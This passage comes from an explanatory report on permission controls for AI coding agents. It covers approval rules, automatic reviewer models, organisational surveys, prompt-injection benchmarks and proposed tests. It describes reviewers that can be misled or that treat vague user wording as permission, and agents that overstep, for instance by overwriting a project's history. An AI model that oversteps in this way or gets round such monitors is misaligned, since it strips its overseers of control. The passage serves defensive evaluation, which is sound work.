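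The rules were weak because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead were approved automatically by an "allow" rule.

Developers tend to write rules that are too broad. Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands, and that many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which in effect allows everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. A control that interrupts too often can therefore protect less than a looser one that people leave on.

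### Moving decisions away from people

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) shows how OpenAI reduces interruptions in Codex. Of every 10,000 actions in an illustrative sample from inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no decision. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody, but a separate model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of the seven refused cases, so a person had to answer only three requests.

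The sandbox removed most of the interruptions using a fixed boundary that requires no judgement. The attention this saves is itself an argument for strict port control, because nobody has to watch each command an agent runs if the agent can't reach anything valuable.

The reviewing model handles the remaining requests much faster than a person, and possibly better. If all seven refusals were correct, a person who noticed 13.6 per cent of dangerous requests would have read 720 prompts and caught about one of the seven. In Anthropic's study, the automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so a tired person adds little as a second check.

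These reviewers also make mistakes. An earlier version of Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against relying on the reviewer for high-stakes infrastructure.

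OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of artificial cases of overreach and 99.3 per cent of artificial prompt injections. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it, and they do not expect such a system to give firm guarantees. A port whose actions cannot be undone therefore still needs a fixed rule or an attentive person. A person can give it that attention if automatic checks have already handled the other 717 questions.

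### What organisations report

Many organisations have removed approvals without having a good record of what their agents do. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

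Respondents were more confident on a broader question, with 84 per cent claiming visibility into how AI systems access their data. The gap suggests that some of them count a partial log as visibility. A partial log is of limited use for a port register, because a team can't monitor actions that nobody recorded or undo effects it doesn't know about.

Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they had to name their two main controls, about a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, told Zorz that defining permissions for a new agent is hard and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. He said organisations plan to tighten access later but rarely do.

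Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) describes another survey, published in March, in which 68 per cent of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. This would happen if agents worked under employees' accounts. Giving each agent its own credential would help without limiting the work it can do.

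Both surveys record what managers believe about their own organisations, so they are better evidence of how companies think about control than of how often agents act unchecked. They also can't show whether the companies that dropped approvals lost any protection, since people may have been approving requests without checking them.

### Tests that would settle the dispute

Existing benchmarks don't show how much protection current models need. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to try 72 attacks ten times each on several agents. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic reviewer, and only 0.09 per cent succeeded without any safeguards. Against GPT-5.6 Sol running with full access, 19 per cent succeeded. But in tests by Li and colleagues, the strongest attack on AgentDojo succeeded every time against another GPT-5.6 model. If a model already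 resists nearly all attacks, strict control reduces the work it finishes and adds little protection against injection, although it could still limit an agent that oversteps without an attacker, as in the incidents of 2026.

A better test would run the agent in a real virtual machine, with real files and network requests, where a script could try to get around a rule on tools. Hempel and colleagues note that the benchmarks they used expose every action as a named tool call, and that none builds an attack from steps that are each legitimate. The test should include such attacks, and attackers who have studied the defence.

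The tasks should also run for hundreds of steps, because small error rates add up. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block is about 10 per cent in a task of 25 actions and 55 per cent in a task of 200. In long tasks, it therefore matters how often the agent recovers from a wrong block, and short tasks hardly measure this.

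Finally, the test should measure the time people spend. Some runs should include a person who approves requests during ordinary work, with dangerous requests as rare as they are in practice. Researchers who did not build any of the defences should run each configuration several times and report finished tasks, harmful effects and minutes of attention for each type of port.

If an agent under strict control stays within a few points of an unrestricted agent's utility on long tasks, critics of strict control would have little left to object to. If its utility keeps falling with each held effect, as it did on AgentDyn, teams would do better to apply strict rules only to payments, secrets and other irreversible effects, and to use staging and snapshots for the rest.
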